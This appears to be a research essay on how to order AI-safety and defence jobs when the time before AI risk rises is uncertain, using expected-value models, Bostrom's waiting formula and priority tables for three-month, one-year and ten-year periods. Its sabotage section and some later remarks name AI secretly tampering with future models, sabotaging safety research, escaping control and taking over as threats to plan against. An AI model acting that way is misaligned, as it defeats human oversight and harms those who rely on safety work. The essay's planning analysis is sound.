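| Average length of the window | Expected value with A first | Expected value with B first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.01 | 3.32 |
| 24 months | 10.09 | 10.04 |

B should go first in the short window because the company will probably not have the four months A needs, even though A is worth five times as much. The best order changes when the average length of the window reaches about seven months.

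The order changes only because A, the longer job, is also worth more per month (2.5 against 2). If the shorter job were worth more per month, it would go first however long the window lasted. So people who disagree about how long the window will last may still agree on much of the order.

Preparing for a long window and getting a short one is also the worse mistake. A company that makes it loses about 9% of the value it could have expected, compared with only about 0.5% for the opposite mistake. With these numbers, a company that is unsure how long the window will be should start with B.

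### Spending time to gain time

A time-buying job changes h itself. Suppose the window lasts six months on average, and two months of work would raise the average to 24. If the company goes straight to job A, its expected value is:

10 × e^(−4/6) = 5.13

If it does the time-buying job first, the window has to stay open for two months at the old rate and then for four months at the new one:

e^(−2/6) × 10 × e^(−4/24) = 6.07

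The time-buying job is worth doing first, even though there is a 28% chance that the window closes before it is finished. In general, it pays if:

time spent < time needed for the later work × (1 − old average ÷ new average)

The limit is three months for job A and about three weeks for job B, so a company with only B left to do shouldn't spend two months on gaining time. Gaining time makes most sense for people with a lot of valuable work left to do.

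Some time-buying jobs are much quicker than others. A demonstration that convinces officials of a danger might take weeks, so it could be worth trying even in a short window. Verification technology takes longer. If the window lasts a year on average, a 10.4-month job has only a 42% chance of finishing in time.

The calculation also assumes that gaining time does no harm. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power and centralise AI development, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A company or government should subtract those risks from the value of the extra months.

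### What the model leaves out

Some jobs matter mainly because others depend on them. Suppose a month of alignment research has no value by itself, but a three-month biodefence project worth 10 can't start without it. The rule gives the alignment research a score of zero and puts it last. The company should instead score the two together, as one four-month job worth 10.

Planning work so that every month produces something useful can add far more value than putting the jobs in the right order. The model assigns no value to an unfinished job, which is about right for brain emulation but wrong for a stockpile, since half the respirators still protect half the people. If the company could divide job A into four one-month parts worth 2.5 each, A should go first even when the window lasts three months on average. The expected value would then be 5.03, compared with 3.32 for the best order when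 A is worth nothing until it is finished.

Some jobs can also run in parallel. Finding problems is faster than fixing them, as the cyber defenders of 2026 found, so AI may finish its part of a job long before people finish theirs. Suppose two jobs each need a month of AI work, and one of them then needs three months of installation by people. If the AI starts with that one, both jobs are done after four months, rather than five in the opposite order. So when AI labour is scarce, jobs with a long delay at the end should start early, even if they aren't the most valuable.

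Sabotage could make a finished job worse than an unfinished one. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* ranks AI secretly tampering with future models as the top danger to guard against before handoff, above sabotaging safety research and escaping. Suppose there is a 10% chance that job A is sabotaged and does 20 units of harm instead of 10 units of good. Its expected value on completion falls to 7, and B should then go first even when the window lasts 24 months on average.

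The company might remove that danger by spending an extra month checking A. In the 24-month case, this would raise the expected value of the two jobs from 7.60 to 9.71. In the three-month case, the value would rise only from 2.76 to 2.79, because the extra month makes A much less likely to finish. A short window therefore weakens the case for careful checking as well as leaving less time for it, so it is important to develop quick checks beforehand.

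A constant closing rate is probably the least realistic assumption. AI progress raises the rate, and some protective work speeds up that progress. For example, an alignment method that makes AI more reliable may also make it better at capability research. The company should count the time it loses this way against the job.

People also learn about the closing rate as they go. Suppose they think the window is equally likely to last three months or 24 months on average. If it is still open after six months, the chance that the longer average is right rises to about 85%, and they can turn to longer jobs. But this reasoning fails if the danger grows with AI's abilities, because six quiet months might only mean that AI is six months closer to being able to escape control.

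### How much extra time is worth

The value of a time-buying job depends on how much safer the extra time makes people. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Kokotajlo's view that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but the present course won't provide it. By Lifland's estimates, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 47 percentage points higher under Plan A than in a race. If the whole difference came from ten extra years, each year would add almost five percentage points on average.

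But Plan A would also bring inspections, published research and much more work on safety, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of time alone. Greenblatt's risk estimates for Plans A and E have the same limitation. There seems to be no published survey of experts on how one, two or five more years would change the chance of solving alignment.

The amount of safety work can grow much faster than the length of the period. A company that spends 10% of its AI labour on safety for three months does the equivalent of 0.3 months of full effort. If it spends 50% for two years, it does 12 months' worth, or 40 times as much. But it has only eight times as long to run experiments that nobody can speed up and to develop ideas that have to come one after another.

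*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out how long it would be worth waiting if safety research removed a constant share of the remaining risk each year. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the starting risk and r is the rate of safety progress. Waiting costs lives, because people die of ordinary causes at a rate m₀, which successful superintelligence would reduce to m₁. The best time to wait is:

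t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 a year and m₁ at 1/1,400. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 70% | 2.7 years | 2% |

When safety research makes almost no progress, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths. When progress is very fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit. The longest waits are best when progress is fairly slow but still worthwhile. Someone who cared about future generations as well as people now alive would accept much longer waits. But as the first row shows, extra years do little good unless people have productive safety work to do. That might be hard to arrange during a pause if the best research depends on experience with new AI systems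 that the pause would prevent.

In Bostrom's scenario with a 1.3-year pause, safety progress is much faster in the first few months than in the following year. If alignment research slows down like this, it should get most of the labour early in the period, and a growing share should go to other jobs after the first year.

### The order for three months, one year and ten years

The six jobs also differ in what they make possible, and in whether people can leave them until later under Forethought's rule.

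| Job | Fixed delay (illustrative) | What it unlocks | Does it buy time? | Can people defer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1 month, for slow experiments and human checking | Safe use of better AI for every other job | Indirectly, by letting people safely use more capable AI | Not for the next model, but partly for superintelligence |
| Software repair | 3.5 months, for testing and installation | Systems that AI can't easily attack | Somewhat, by preventing theft and closing routes to power | Some of the search for flaws, but not the ability to repair them |
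| Biodefence stockpiles | 30 months, for manufacturing | Protection from new diseases | Very little | No |
| Treaty verification | 10 months, for building and installing devices | An agreement between countries that don't trust each other | Yes, this is its main benefit | No |
| Decision advice | 1 month, for people to test the advice and act on it | Better choices about all the other jobs | Possibly, if it helps rivals agree | Mostly, except for decisions that are due soon |
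| Brain emulation | 30 months, for scanning and experiments | Fast researchers with human minds | No | Yes, in a short window |

The next table lists the jobs in the order they should get AI labour and skilled staff when there isn't enough for all of them. It assumes that AI makes the work about 100 times as fast. The order is based on judgment as well as the formula, because nobody has measured the values the formula uses.

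| Priority | Three months | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment research | Treaty verification | Treaty verification |
| 2 | Software repair, for the company's own systems | Alignment research | Biodefence stockpiles |
| 3 | Decision advice, mainly about handoff | Software repair | Alignment research |
| 4 | Treaty verification, limited to evidence for governments | Decision advice | Software repair |
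| 5 | No biodefence stockpiles | Biodefence stockpiles, from existing factories | Brain emulation |
| 6 | No brain emulation | No brain emulation | Decision advice on questions that can wait |

In three months, the company can finish little except alignment research and decision advice. Those take 2.8 months if done one after the other, so the company would have to overlap them to keep part of its lead for the period after handoff. Securing its own software comes second, because a theft could leave even less time and staff can repair code they control within weeks. Hospitals and power grids would mostly have to rely on earlier repairs.

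If the period lasts a year, treaty verification becomes the first priority, although alignment research should still get most of the AI labour. Verification needs only about 12 days of AI work at this speed, followed by ten months of work by engineers and inspectors. Starting it first delays alignment research very little, but putting it off for even two months would mean it finishes too late. If governments are clearly unwilling to use verification, alignment research should go first and the company should concentrate on changing their minds.

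If the period lasts ten years, all six jobs fit, so choosing which to leave out matters less than deciding when to start the slow ones. Stockpiles move up to second place because governments can order them at once with little help from AI. Brain emulation becomes realistic for the first time, but it should follow the alignment research that makes the AIs working on it trustworthy. Much of the decision advice can wait until AI is better at it.

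A ten-year agreement might end early. If the risk of that stays constant at Lifland's estimate, the agreement would last about 10 to 12 years on average. If the average is ten years, a brain emulation project that takes three and a half years has about a 70% chance of finishing before the agreement ends if it starts immediately, but only about 43% if it starts in five years.

People must make many preparations before they know how long the period will last. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* considers a similar choice about which AGI timelines to prepare for. It recommends weighing each timeline by its probability and by how much a strategy would achieve if that timeline came true. Short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but longer ones give people more time to build resources and understand the problem.

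Suppose a foundation can pay for either better alignment tests or early work on monitoring devices. The tests are worth 10 if the window lasts three months, 6 if it lasts one year and 3 if it lasts ten years. The work on devices is worth 0, 12 and 8. If the three windows have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the tests are the better choice, with an expected value of 7.4 against 5.2. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the devices are better, with 7.6 against 6.6. Forecasters disagree by far more than those 20 percentage points, so a foundation with enough money for both has good reason to divide it between them.
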